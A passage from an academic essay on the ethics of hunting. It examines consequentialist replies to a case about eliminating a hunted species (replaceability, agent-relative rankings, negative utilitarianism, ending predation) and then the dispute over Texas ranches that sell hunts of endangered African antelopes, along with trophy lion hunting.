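A consequentialist can answer the test case by counting the good lives that elimination would prevent, by ranking outcomes differently for each person who acts, or by agreeing that the species should be eliminated. Each answer also commits the consequentialist to conclusions about other cases, and some of those conclusions are harder to accept than the answer itself.

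### Counting the lives that would be lost

On the total view, managers should leave a hunted herd alone if its animals mostly have good lives. People have long used similar reasoning to defend eating meat. In 1896 the British essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since farmers would keep no pigs if nobody ate them. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. Someone who eats a pig is partly responsible for its death, but also for the existence of the next pig, whose pleasant life is supposed to make up for the loss of the first.

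Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animal rights, attacked the argument for decades. In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (December 1896), he replied that nobody can show that being born is an advantage to a pig, so a philosopher who eats bacon cannot claim to have struck a bargain with the pig. He later named the argument "Logic of the Larder" in an essay of that title, which he included in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914). Philosophers still use the name.

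Salt's main objection was that we cannot compare existing with not existing. A living animal can be better or worse off, but creating an animal does not benefit it, because before then there is no animal to benefit. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* he predicted that reasoning from such comparisons would lead to "grotesque conclusions". His poem *The Cry of the Might Have Been* mocks this reasoning through a chorus of unborn pigs, who reproach vegetarians for robbing them of their birthright to live in muck, grow fat and have their throats cut.

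If Salt is right, the good lives lost by sterilising the herd don't count against doing it, because the animals that would have lived them never exist. Singer thinks Salt's objection proves too much, and uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her child will have a disability unless she takes a harmless pill. Another woman, not yet pregnant, learns that a child she conceives now will have the same disability, but that she can avoid this by waiting three months. Either child would still have a life worth living. Most people think that the first woman should take the pill and the second should wait, and that they would act equally wrongly if they did not. But only the first woman's child could complain of being worse off, since the second woman would have had a different child if she had waited. To explain why she was wrong not to wait, we have to compare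 the child she has with one who never existed.

The example shows that such comparisons can make sense, but not that creating a good life is better than creating none. Both women are going to have a child, while the managers are deciding whether there will be any animals at all. In a comment on Singer's chapter, the philosopher Leslie Francis similarly doubts that we can explain our duties to future generations by claiming that bringing more people into existence has value.

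Singer contrasts the total view with the prior-existence view, which counts only the welfare of those who exist already or will exist whatever we decide. The prior-existence view forbids killing the invented herd, because each animal would lose about ten years of life, but it allows sterilising the animals painlessly. It therefore rules out only the version of the test case in which they are killed.

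#### Breeding animals to be hunted

The total view objects to sterilisation too, because it prevents good lives. By the same reasoning, creating more good lives is good even if hunters end them, which opponents of hunting will like even less. On the values assumed for the invented herd, the harm of a hunter's shot equals the value of five years of life. A rancher who breeds deer for hunters therefore makes the world better if the deer live for more than five years on average before hunters shoot them. Adding a second hunted herd would double the amount of hunting and still count as a large improvement.

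Salt anticipates this extension in his satire *The Dilemma of the Dean*. The Dean's visitors conclude that he shows consideration for the fox because he is not a sportsman, and little for the pig because he eats meat. Someone who thinks the demand for bacon is good for pigs should also think the demand for foxhunting is good for foxes, at least where hunts keep up fox numbers.

On the total view, a rancher could probably do more good by filling the land with contented mice that nobody shoots than by breeding deer for hunters. Singer points out that if it is good to create happy lives, it is presumably good to create as many as the planet can hold, and small animals need less room. This weakens the case for breeding deer, but few ranchers or conservationists would welcome the alternative. Singer adds that the same argument would apply to human beings with the minds of infants, whom people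 could breed, treat well and then kill for their organs.

John and Sebo accept the larder argument in theory and reject it in practice. They cite an experiment in which people thought the tree kangaroos of Papua New Guinea less capable of suffering when they regarded them as food, but not when they learned that storms killed them. In a 2015 study, people who tried to eat only humanely raised meat broke their own rules more often than vegetarians did, and felt less guilty about it. John and Sebo conclude that most people should simply refuse to eat animals. They are unsure how far these effects extend beyond meat, so the evidence is only suggestive about ranches that breed animals for sport. Even if the effects do extend to such ranches, a ranch that avoided them would still be acceptable under John and Sebo's criterion of right action.

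Singer tries to limit replaceability by distinguishing animals that want to go on living from animals that are conscious but have no sense of their own future. Killing an animal that wants to live thwarts that desire, and creating another animal with its own desires does not make up for it. Singer compares each new desire to a debt in a ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debt. In the same way, we have reason to give water to thirsty people but no reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them water.

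The ledger gives nobody a reason to breed animals for hunters. But it also seems to favour extinction, because every life leaves some desires unsatisfied and so counts as a slight loss. Singer recognises this and adds a separate value for good lives that does not depend on anyone's desires. He thinks a universe of happy sheep would be better than one with no conscious beings. He admits that he has no easy way to weigh the two kinds of value when they conflict, as they do for a herd that is hunted but mostly happy.

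Singer also has to say which animals care about their future. Another philosopher commenting on the chapter describes a cow walking towards greener grass. If someone painlessly kills her on the way, she never gets what she wanted, even though she has no idea of death. By that standard most hunted animals have some interest in staying alive, though perhaps a short-term one. Killing a herd would then thwart many desires, but sterilising it would not thwart any desire to go on living.

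### Ranking outcomes by who does the killing

Other consequentialists try to keep the constraint against killing by including it in the ranking of outcomes. Consequentialists ordinarily use one ranking for everyone, but agent-relative consequentialists let it differ from person to person, so that an outcome in which I kill can be worse from my point of view than one in which other people kill more. Each person should still bring about the outcome that ranks highest on their own ranking. Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore have both defended versions of this view.

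Suppose a ranger can stop poachers from killing five elephants only by shooting one elephant. Every killing counts as −1, and a killing by the person doing the ranking counts as a further −*w*. The ranger scores refusing at −5 and shooting at −1 − *w*, and so should refuse whenever *w* is more than 4. A bystander, who kills nothing in either case, scores refusing at −5 and shooting at −1, and so prefers that the ranger shoot.

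In general, killing *k* animals to prevent *D* other killings scores −(1 + *w*)*k*, while refusing scores −*D*. The killing is right only if

*D* ≥ (1 + *w*) × *k*.

This is the formula for a constraint with a threshold *T* equal to 1 + *w*. The managers of the invented herd would prevent three killings for each one they committed, so they should refuse if *w* is more than 2. Setting *w* to infinity gives the absolutist's answer.

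The ranking needs a further adjustment for a farmer whose snares are about to kill five elephants and who can save them only by shooting a sixth. All six would be the farmer's victims, so the extra weight applies to them all, and the ranking still favors shooting. To forbid the shooting, as the constraint does, the extra weight has to apply only to killings that the farmer would commit now. The ranking then depends on when the act takes place as well as on who acts.

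This ranking partly answers Scheffler's objection that anyone who wants something achieved normally has reason to choose the option that achieves it better. If the ranger most wants not to kill, refusing to shoot is that option. But Scheffler can still ask why the ranger should want that more than having fewer elephants killed. The ranking doesn't explain this, because it gives extra weight to not killing on the basis that people already thought the ranger should not shoot.

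This view may keep little of consequentialism. Under the definition used here, the right act is the one with the best overall outcome, but on this view no outcome is best overall. The bystander has a reason to talk the ranger into doing what the ranger ought not to do. The method can also reproduce almost any rule. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to hunt on Sundays can rank their own Sunday hunting below every other outcome. If consequentialism includes all such rankings, it no longer rules anything out, and we learn very little from the fact that consequentialists can answer the test case. John and Sebo note that philosophers disagree about how widely the term applies, and they limit their discussion to theories that are impartial and reject the distinction between acts and omissions.

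The extra weight on killing, like the constraint it imitates, gives no reason against sterilisation, because the managers kill no animals. To object to sterilisation, an agent-relative consequentialist would have to add another weight, against ending a species or interfering with animals' bodies, and explain that too.

### Accepting the conclusion

Negative utilitarians can agree that the herd should be killed, since it will suffer if it survives. The best-known objection to their view is R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). The philosopher Karl Popper had suggested aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that would destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian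 ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thinks we would all call this wicked.

Smart attacked only part of Popper's position, because Popper also had principles against tyranny and for tolerance. Smart replied that we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run once the weapon had been used. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, later argued in *Negative utilitarianism* that it would be uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian in that sense.

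Eliminating the herd is a small version of what Smart's ruler would do. Someone who accepts eliminating deer but not people needs to explain the difference. Grief can't explain it, because if everyone dies at once nobody is left to mourn. They could say that people's lives contain goods that outweigh their suffering while deer's lives do not, but a negative utilitarian who says this gives up the claim that only suffering counts.

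In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies to this objection by arguing that traditional utilitarians could also have to kill and replace everyone. In one version, the world has become a paradise without suffering, and the replacements would be only slightly happier in total. A traditional utilitarian should approve of the replacement, but a negative utilitarian has no reason to, because there was no suffering to prevent. Knutsson also describes replacements who would suffer more than we do but whose extra happiness would outweigh the extra suffering. In that case, the traditional utilitarian should kill and replace everyone, but the negative utilitarian should not.

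This is a good defence against other utilitarians, but it doesn't make the ruler's act less wicked. If both theories can require killing everyone, someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt both. Knutsson's third answer is that the loss would be smaller than we suppose, since most people and animals have bad lives. That might persuade someone who agrees with him, but it is much less convincing for a paradise with only a few minor pains.

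### Ending predation

A person need not be a negative utilitarian to think that some species should disappear. McMahan (2015), in *The Moral Problem of Predation*, counts both the suffering of prey and the good lives that predators cut short. He argues that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, so anyone who can prevent it has some reason to, whether a person or a tiger causes it. He claims only that we have a moral reason to reduce predation, which stronger reasons may outweigh. People could reduce it by sterilising predators so that they gradually died out, or one day by altering their genes so that their descendants ate plants.

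McMahan makes an exception for human beings, who can choose to stop hunting. So the hunting in the test case is the one kind of predation that could end without any species dying out.

The main objection, which McMahan raised in 2010, is that herbivores might multiply until they starved. Deaths from hunger can be slower and more numerous than deaths from predation. The rabbits of Macquarie Island illustrate the risk, even if the loss of the cats was only part of the cause. McMahan accepts that this is a strong objection to almost any attempt to remove predators now, but thinks it may weaken as ecological knowledge improves. Managers might eventually limit herbivores with contraceptives instead of predators, and some island ecosystems have flourished for long periods without predators of this kind. He recalls that Rutherford, a pioneer of atomic physics, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine"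 in 1933. That example shows that experts can be too pessimistic, but it is no reason to expect this problem to be solved.

Some of these choices already arise. McMahan notes that only several hundred Siberian tigers remain, so the ecological effects of their decline have probably already happened. Conservationists could restore the tigers to their old range, but many more animals would then die violently for as long as the tigers survived. McMahan thinks this suffering is a reason to let the tigers die out in that region, unless another predator would take their place. On an island in Lake Superior where inbreeding had weakened the wolves, three ecologists proposed bringing in more wolves to control the moose. McMahan would prefer to sterilise moose if a suitable method existed. He concedes that without either measure more moose might starve, which could be worse than being killed by wolves.

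McMahan agrees that a species can have value apart from its members, but thinks other values can outweigh it. He imagines a rare carnivore that eats only the people of one remote region. Few would ask those people to put up with it for the sake of the species. If human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, McMahan argues, the suffering of very many animals can too. That seems right. But the example involves people defending themselves, which many would think justified however much harm it caused or prevented in total, so it does little to show how much animal suffering would outweigh a species' value.

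Bramble prefers killing predators painlessly to changing their genes. Genetic change would take time and would alter when the surviving prey mated, so different young would be born. Most of the prey that later lived in safety would therefore exist only because of the plan, and would not have been worse off without it. Killing predators now would protect animals that already exist.

To answer the worry that this would mean killing innocents on a large scale, Bramble imagines that an evil scientist has brainwashed a large group of people into hunting others. Nobody can cure them, and locking them up would cause them intense pain. Bramble thinks we should kill them painlessly to save their victims. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the potential victims could live normal lives, while many of the rescued prey would soon face hunger or disease unless managers also controlled their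 numbers. Killing predators also changes which prey are born later, so Bramble's argument has to rest mainly on the prey alive now, or else on the total view, which may favour replacing them.

William and Amanda MacAskill made a similar case for a general audience in 2015, after an American dentist shot a well-known lion called Cecil in Zimbabwe. They argued that killing a lion could save the many zebras, wildebeest and buffalo it would otherwise eat, and that a lion's life matters no more than theirs. The same ecological objection applies. Other lions may eat the spared zebras, and if none do, the zebras may run short of grass. The MacAskills' argument works only if most of the spared animals go on to have good lives.

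### The older objection from predators

McMahan takes seriously the conclusion that we should stop predators, but for more than a century other writers have treated it as proof that animals have no rights. The Scottish philosopher D. G. Ritchie, in *Natural Rights* (1895), asked whether defenders of animal rights must put blackbirds to death for eating worms, and keep cats indoors at night in case they kill mice. He was attacking Salt, who accused him the next year of using Stephen's argument about the pig. Later critics applied the point to wild ecosystems. Sagoff observed that almost every animal in nature suffers violence before it grows up, and Callicott argued that if rabbits have rights we must protect them from foxes as well as from people. The philosopher Roger Scruton warned in 1996 that a law enforcing the rights of other species would soon drive predators to extinction.

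Regan replied that a fox cannot violate a rabbit's rights, because the fox is not a moral agent. Aaltola collects several objections to this. Stephen Clark pointed out that the rabbit suffers the same harm whether or not its attacker is a moral agent. Steve Sapontzis pointed out that we stop a small child from tormenting a cat, although the child is not a moral agent either. Dale Jamieson argued that a right can be a claim on anyone able to help, not only on whoever does the harm. If so, we owe the rabbit something even though the fox does no wrong.

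A better reply is that the fox has a claim too. It needs to eat, so stopping it would harm it, while leaving it alone would only fail to help the rabbit. If our duty not to harm is stronger than our duty to help, we should usually leave the fox alone. Aaltola uses this argument, which fits well with a constraint against killing. It is less convincing when we could save the rabbit without much harm to the fox, for instance by frightening it away from one burrow. But, as Aaltola says, rescuing an occasional rabbit is hardly absurd, and many people would do it if a fox chased one through their picnic.

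Defenders of rights can also appeal to ecology. Evelyn Pluhar argued that preventing predation in general would cause more deaths and suffering than it stopped. This reply depends on present circumstances and would no longer hold if McMahan's hopes for ecology came true. Milburn (2015), in *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem*, argues that even strong animal rights need not require us to protect prey. He holds that intervention is called for when a person is responsible. If a zookeeper puts a deer in a wolf's enclosure, the zookeeper wrongs the deer, but when a wolf kills a deer in a remote forest, usually nobody wrongs it.

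Another response is to accept that we should stop predation if we can, as Sapontzis does. McMahan argues that most people's disbelief is weak evidence against this conclusion. He compares their disbelief to the agreement among white people in the American South before the Civil War that slavery was permissible. People's beliefs about animals are open to similar distortion because people benefit from using animals.

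These replies conflict, but either would defend animal rights against Ritchie's objection. One is that rights do not lead to the conclusion, and the other is that the conclusion is not absurd.

### When an absurd conclusion refutes a claim

In logic, a reductio proves a claim false by deriving a contradiction from it. Aaltola points out that arguments against animal rights usually derive only a conclusion that strikes people as odd, and that reaction depends on their culture and habits. The test case is an argument of this kind. A world without the hunted species contains no contradiction, so the critic has to give another reason to think that bringing it about would be wrong.

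Aaltola's main criticism is that such arguments tend to be circular. Some critics call equality between people and animals absurd but, when asked why, rely on the assumption that people matter more, which is the point in dispute. Someone who uses the test case to defend hunting can make the same mistake. If they think eliminating the herd is absurd because hunting it was not wrong, they have assumed that premise 1 is false without proving it.

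They can avoid the circle by giving a different reason, but the obvious ones don't help them much:

- If elimination is wrong because it kills animals, that is also a reason against hunting them.
- If it is wrong because the species would be lost, an opponent of hunting can agree. So can a hunter, but the reason does not show that hunting is permissible.
- If it is wrong because the animals have good lives ahead of them, then each animal that a hunter kills early loses part of a good life too.

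The last reason can support hunting only if the animals would not exist without hunters. That claim returns us to the larger argument, and it is false for the invented herd, which would do better if the hunters stopped.

Aaltola's other main criticism is that these arguments leave out every principle except the one under attack. People who believe in animal rights also believe in self-defence, in duties to those close to them and in limits on how much they must sacrifice, and they use these to settle conflicts. Choosing between the claims of different people is often painfully hard too, yet nobody concludes that people have no rights. Someone who objects to hunting usually cares about other things as well, such as the animals' lives and freedom, and the test case works only by leaving those out. This criticism does not help someone who wants only to minimise hunting, since they have no other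 principle to leave out.

Aaltola adds that such arguments often persuade by making people laugh, as when someone asks whether carrots have rights too. Ritchie's blackbird example has some of this effect, though Salt's example of unborn pigs shows that defenders of animals can use the same tactic. But pointing out the humor in an argument does not answer it.

An absurd conclusion can still count against the view that implies it. If we could dismiss any unwelcome result as a matter of viewpoint, we could not object to a surgeon who kills one patient to save five, or to Smart's ruler. A reaction is better evidence when the people who have it gain nothing from it and disagree about the claim being tested. If McMahan is right about people's habits of thought, their reactions to ending predation meet these conditions badly. Reactions to the test case probably meet them better, because both hunters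 and their opponents are likely to think it wrong to eliminate a species merely to prevent people from hunting it, and opponents of hunting have nothing obvious to gain from that judgment.

If that reaction is sound, at least one premise must be false, and we can look for it by changing one premise at a time. Suppose we replace "hunting is bad" with "starvation is bad", which almost everyone accepts. The argument then implies that we should eliminate any species that sometimes starves. This conclusion is still absurd, so the objection to hunting was not the source of the problem. If we instead keep the claim that hunting is bad but replace the instruction to minimise it with a rule against hunting, the absurd conclusion no longer follows. The test case therefore refutes premise 2, read as an instruction to minimise each bad thing whatever else we lose.

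The test case gives most opponents of hunting no reason to change their view. Those who accept a constraint against hunting never held premise 2. Those who hold the total view don't minimise anything in isolation, and their view instead raises problems about replacing herds and breeding animals for hunters. Those who value species can weigh them against hunting without contradiction. Negative utilitarians do hold a version of premise 2, applied to suffering, but the test case gives them a reason to reconsider only if they find elimination unacceptable, and some of them don't.

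## Species kept alive for hunting in Texas and Africa

The test case is invented, but hunters have accused a real animal rights group of reasoning the same way. Friends of Animals, an advocacy group based in Connecticut, went to court over the hunting of three African antelopes in Texas: the scimitar-horned oryx, the addax and the dama gazelle. Texas ranchers bred the antelopes in large numbers and sold hunters the chance to shoot some.

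All three species come from the Sahara and the dry grasslands around it, where war, livestock and uncontrolled hunting destroyed most of the herds. The oryx did worst, disappearing from the wild around the end of the 1980s.

### From a few dozen antelopes to thousands

The scimitar-horned oryx survived in captivity. *Scimitar-horned Oryx* (Chardonnet, Newby and colleagues, 2024) traces the captive population to about 48 animals caught in the 1960s, about 29 of which went to the United States. In the late 1970s David Bamberger, a Texan landowner, set aside more than 600 acres for the species, and American zoos sent him animals to breed. He raised hundreds of oryx and supplied some to other ranchers.

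Many of those ranchers sold hunts. CBS News' *Can hunting endangered animals save the species?* (2012), the transcript of a *60 Minutes* report, lists prices of $4,500 for an oryx and about $10,000 for a dama gazelle. Ranchers told the programme that they let hunters kill no more than 10% of a herd each year. Bamberger said he would not allow hunting on his own land, but he thought few people who live off their land would keep antelopes out of altruism alone.

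The most widely quoted herd counts come from the Exotic Wildlife Association, which represents the ranchers. Tony Freemantle, a journalist who covered the dispute, gives its figures for the 1970s. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removal of the Regulation That Excludes* (2012) gives the association's 2010 census of member ranches and a much lower estimate by the Sahelo-Saharan Interest Group, a network of conservation specialists.

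| | Texas in the 1970s (industry) | Member ranches in 2010 (industry) | All captive animals worldwide (specialists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scimitar-horned oryx | 32 | 11,032 | 4,000–5,000 |
| Addax | 2 | 5,112 | 1,500 |
| Dama gazelle | 9 | 894 | 750 |

The industry counted more antelopes on its members' ranches than the specialists counted worldwide. The specialists' estimate may be older, and they may have missed private herds. Pat Condy, who ran a wildlife centre in Texas that breeds endangered species, estimated that Texas ranches held between 6,000 and 10,000 oryx. Even by the low figures, ranchers bred thousands of oryx from a few dozen.

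### The lawsuits and the permit rule

In 2005 the US government listed the three species as endangered, which normally makes it illegal to hunt them without a permit. On the same day the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2005), the agency that enforces the law, exempted animals bred in captivity in the United States. It argued that hunting surplus animals paid for the breeding and might reduce the hunting of wild herds.

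Friends of Animals and other opponents sued. In June 2009 a federal judge ruled the exemption illegal because the Endangered Species Act requires the agency to publish each application and let the public comment on it. The judge did not decide whether the hunts helped the species.

The agency ended the exemption on 4 April 2012. Friends of Animals, in *Persistence Has Paid* (2012), welcomed the change as "written-in-stone protection" for the antelopes. But ranchers could still sell hunts if they had a $200 five-year registration and a $100 annual permit, according to Scientific American's *Hunting of Rare, Exotic Antelopes Now Limited under New U.S. Rule*.

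The permit fees were tiny compared with the income from hunting. A ranch with 200 oryx that let hunters shoot 20 a year at $4,500 each would take in $90,000 a year and pay about $140 a year for its permits. The Associated Press (2014) later reported that the two permits cost $700 in total, still less than the price of one hunt.

Even so, few ranchers applied. Charly Seale, who directed the Exotic Wildlife Association, said only about 10% had done so when the rule took effect. An agency spokesperson counted about 50 applications from the association's 400 ranches and said half of the applications had already been approved. Many ranchers who had not applied objected to federal inspectors coming onto their land, or to the government telling them what to do with animals they had bought. Kevin Reid, who owned a hunting ranch, said he would keep his herd and continue selling hunts of old males.

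### What happened to the herds

Seale had predicted on *60 Minutes* that half the animals would be gone in five years and virtually all in ten. He also said their value had already fallen by about half since the agency announced the rule. The Arizona Daily Star, also citing Seale, reported a fall of up to 40% by April 2012. Some ranchers sold their herds while they could, and others sold more hunts. Bamberger told Freemantle that some ranchers had lined up every oryx they owned and shot them.

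By early 2014 the association estimated that Texas had only about half as many oryx as in 2010, as Keys reports in *Congress to consider exempting "Three Amigos"*. In January 2014 Congress ordered the agency, through a clause in a spending law, to restore the exemption, and it did so on 19 March. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Reinstatement of the Regulation That Excludes* (2014) requires that hunting contribute to sustaining captive numbers or to possible reintroduction, and that ranchers keep records, maintain genetic diversity and prevent crossbreeding. Friends of Animals sued again and lost on appeal in the D.C. Circuit, which held in *Friends of Animals v. Jewell* (2016) that Congress had acted within its powers.

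In 2015 the association surveyed its members again and counted 5,708 oryx, about 48% fewer than in 2010. Ranchers see this as proof that endangered antelopes need hunters. The number probably did fall, since people on both sides expected ranchers to get rid of animals and several witnesses saw them do it. The size of the fall is less certain, because both counts come from an organisation that was campaigning against the permit rule, and different ranchers may have answered each time.

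The fall also doesn't show what would happen if hunting ended. Hunting remained legal and profitable for anyone willing to apply, so the two years were a test of how ranchers respond to regulation they resent. A complete ban might have reduced the herds further, as the agency's reasoning in 2005 suggests.

Since then the herds seem to have recovered. Chardonnet and colleagues report educated guesses of 8,000 to 10,000 oryx in the United States, and an undated article in Lone Star Outdoor News reports 12,000 oryx, 5,000 addax and 1,500 dama gazelles on Texas ranches. Ranchers still sell hunts. The Texas Observer reports that in April 2024 a luxury lodge west of Dallas was offering 30 species to hunters, including the oryx and the addax.

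### "Not in Texas, no"

In the *60 Minutes* report of 29 January 2012, the correspondent Lara Logan asked Priscilla Feral, the president of Friends of Animals, whether she would rather the antelopes did not exist in Texas at all. Feral said she did not want to see them on hunting ranches or valued for their body parts, and added, "I don't think you create a life to shoot it." Logan then asked whether, if the animals existed only to be hunted, she would rather they did not exist at all. Feral answered, "Not in Texas, no."

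Logan's question was limited to animals that exist only to be hunted, and Feral's answer was limited to Texas. Elsewhere in the same interview she said the future for oryxes was in Africa. She had helped create a reserve in Senegal for 175 of them.

Hunting organisations and magazines widely retold this as a wish for extinction. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *The Story Behind the 60 Minutes Report on U.S. Game Ranches* (2012) prints the whole exchange accurately, then asserts that Friends of Animals would rather the species went extinct than let people hunt them. Petersen's Hunting's *60 Minutes Tackles Hunting Endangered Species in Texas* also quotes her correctly, but ends by suggesting that she may soon get her wish to see the oryx gone from Texas "and the planet". The Union Sportsmen's Alliance claimed that opponents of hunting had clearly said they would prefer to see the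 species "totally extinct". Scientific American, which did not fully side with either the ranchers or the group, reported her view as being about Texas.

A fairer version of the hunters' complaint is that Feral may not have wanted the oryx to die out, but ending the ranches would have made extinction more likely if Texas held most of the world's oryx. Whether this is right depends on how much the species relied on the ranches.

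### The return to Chad

In March 2016 a cargo plane carried 25 oryx from Abu Dhabi to Chad, and that August conservationists released 21 into the Ouadi Rimé–Ouadi Achim reserve, which is about the size of Scotland. By May 2024 they had released 296 oryx there and recorded 557 births and 157 deaths in the wild. Many oryx died from disease and poor diet in 2018, and more died from heat and poor grazing in 2024, but only one is known to have been shot.

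Three surveys in 2023 produced estimates of 608 to 646 oryx, with wide margins of error. At the end of that year the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from Extinct in the Wild to Endangered on its Red List. New Lines Magazine's *How the Scimitar-Horned Oryx Became a Conservation Unicorn* puts the population at around 700 ten years after the first release, while Smithsonian magazine's *How Smithsonian Science Is Helping the Scimitar-Horned Oryx Recover—and Thrive* (2026) puts it at over 600. The animals are not yet safe, because they all live in one reserve, where they compete with growing herds of livestock.

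Most of the credit belongs to the government of Chad and to Abu Dhabi, whose late ruler had collected close to 8,000 oryx. Abu Dhabi's environment agency led the project. In 2014 geneticists found that the agency's herd carried only 7 of the 43 maternal lineages then known in captivity, so the agency flew in oryx from the United States and Europe and bred them as a "world herd". The most genetically diverse animals came from zoos that use shared records to plan breeding.

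Texas contributed through Fossil Rim, the wildlife centre that Condy ran. The centre sent oryx to the world herd, tested tracking collars on its own animals and sent staff to Chad to fit them. Because it is a conservation centre with paying visitors, its part in the project is weak evidence about ranches that sell hunts. Chardonnet and colleagues praise the private ranches in general terms but do not count any animals that came from them. Main (2020), in *A behind-the-scenes look at Texas' exotic animal ranches*, found that only a few Texas ranches join the managed breeding programmes.

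In 2014 Michael Harris, a lawyer for Friends of Animals, challenged the exemption's sponsor in Congress to name one scientific report showing that hunting captive animals had helped to restore wild populations. The Chad project doesn't meet that challenge. On what Treves and colleagues call the indirect path, hunting fees clearly reached the ranchers and paid for antelopes, but the link from the Texas ranches to restoration in Africa is poorly documented.

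The ranches may still have been useful as insurance, even if their oryx were never needed. If disease had destroyed the Gulf herds, conservationists would have been glad of the Texas animals. But the ranches were one of several safeguards for the oryx, since there were also thousands in the Gulf and about 1,000 in well-managed zoo programmes. The ranchers have a better case with the dama gazelle. Lone Star Outdoor News reports only 250 to 300 left in the wild and 1,000 to 1,500 on Texas ranches. Someone who values species should therefore worry more about losing the gazelle ranches than the oryx ranches.

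### Why the position is consistent

A rule against killing antelopes does not require anyone to breed them. Feral can therefore hold that hunting oryx is wrong, including those already on the ranches, and that breeding them for paying hunters is also wrong. These views are consistent, although her critics treat them as contradictory, because a person can object to creating an animal for a certain purpose and still defend its life once it exists.

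The same is true of people. If a company planned to breed children to fight one another for an audience, we could say those children should never be conceived. Nobody would think we wanted to harm them or wanted humanity to end.

Someone who only wanted to minimise killing would have welcomed the Texas ranchers who shot all their oryx in 2012. As with the invented herd, killing every animal at once eventually means fewer deaths than yearly hunting, in this case after ten years. Feral, by contrast, asked for the hunts to stop, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuits asked for a permit process with public comment.

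People who accept constraints still have to consider the foreseeable results of their actions. Friends of Animals had plenty of warning that some ranchers would dispose of their animals if the exemption ended. But the group killed no antelopes, and the ranchers had a cheap and legal alternative, so most of the responsibility lies with the ranchers. A consequentialist would reply that the antelopes still died, and that a campaign should be judged partly by its opponents' likely reactions. Friends of Animals could have met some of this criticism by offering to house unwanted animals, although moving thousands of antelopes would have cost far more than a lawsuit.

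Another part of Feral's position is a view about where a species belongs, which doesn't follow from a constraint. When Logan asked whether the oryx would be safer if it lived in both places, Feral answered that what mattered was its survival in its native lands. An individualist has no obvious reason to prefer an oryx in Senegal to one in Texas that nobody hunts, and none of Feral's objections to shooting applies to Bamberger's herd, which lived in Texas without being hunted.

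The total view gives a more direct reason to disagree with Feral. If ranch oryx live well for several years before hunters shoot them, their lives may count in favour of the ranches, as in the replaceability argument about pigs. She would have to reply that nobody wrongs an antelope by not breeding it.

### Should people stop breeding animals they own?

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, takes the refusal to breed much further. He argues that animals have a right not to be property, and that domestication made them permanently dependent on owners. He thinks people should care for the domesticated animals that now exist but breed no more, even if dogs and cows die out. He applies this to well-loved pets as well as farm animals.

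Ranch antelopes are not domesticated, but Texas law classes them as livestock and private property, the status Francione objects to. His conclusion that people should stop breeding domesticated animals is also easier to accept for these antelopes than for dogs. If ranchers stopped breeding oryx, the species would continue in Chad, but dogs have no wild population.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, two Canadian writers on political philosophy and animals, reject Francione's conclusion. They agree that people wronged animals by domesticating them, but they deny that the remedy is for those animals' descendants to die out. They argue that when a society has brought people in by force to serve others, justice requires it to accept their descendants as members. They think we should likewise treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens, with a right to care and a say, through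 people who understand them, in how they live. They also think dependence is not degrading, since everyone depends on others for much of their life.

They also object to how a domesticated species would be ended. Animals left to themselves will mate, so people would have to separate or sterilise every member of the species. That would interfere with the animals alive today for a result that does not benefit them.

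This objection is awkward to apply in Texas. A fenced ranch has few predators large enough to control its antelopes. If the owner stops selling hunts and lets the herd breed, it will eventually outgrow the grass, and then someone must shoot, sterilise, feed or move the surplus. An opponent of hunting who also opposed sterilisation would have few choices left. Donaldson and Kymlicka allow some limits on breeding within a shared community, and a contraceptive vaccine would interfere with an antelope less than shooting it would.

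The philosopher Frauke Albersmeier has defended a qualified version of the case for ending domesticated species against their criticism. One way to qualify it is to make it depend on how people are likely to treat the animals. If owners could be trusted to treat cows as citizens, there would be little reason to stop breeding them. But if most owners will go on using them, each new calf is likely to be wronged, and not breeding it protects everyone's interests at least as well as breeding it would. The ranch antelopes fit this version well. Feral objected to animals existing only to be hunted, and that objection doesn't apply to antelopes that people keep for the animals' own sake.

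### Wild lions

Ranchers control antelope numbers, but wild lions breed on their own, so the argument for selling lion hunts is mainly about land. Hunting companies lease large areas of Africa that few tourists visit, and if the companies leave, farmers and their cattle may replace the wildlife.

Peter Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2007 that hunting operators used at least 1.4 million square kilometres of sub-Saharan Africa, more than the national parks covered, and earned at least $201 million a year before costs. In 2012 Lindsey and other colleagues estimated that lions brought in between 5% and 17% of trophy hunting income, depending on the country, and that a ban on lion hunting could make hunting unprofitable on about 60,000 square kilometres.

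In 2019 the ecologist John Vucetich and colleagues used lion hunting to demonstrate argument analysis, a method of writing out every factual and ethical premise that a conclusion depends on. If a premise is false or missing, the argument fails. A simplified argument for lion hunting, in different words from theirs, runs:

1. Without income from lion hunts, people would turn some lion habitat into farmland.
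2. No other source of money would protect that habitat.
3. Hunters kill few enough lions that the population gains overall.
4. People may kill some lions to protect the habitat of others.
5. So people may sell lion hunts in these places.

Premise 1 is plausible for some areas and false for others. Since lion hunts bring in at most 17% of the income, many operators could stay in business on buffalo and antelope hunts alone. Lindsey and colleagues thought operators could not do this in the 60,000 square kilometres, but even there the land would be lost only if nobody else wanted to keep it for wildlife.

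Premise 2 is harder to establish, because it rules out every alternative. Photographic tourism works best where roads are good and animals are easy to see, so it won't replace hunting everywhere. Donors could pay instead. They have not offered enough so far, but people in rich countries could choose to give more. A government that sells hunts also has less reason to look for other funding.

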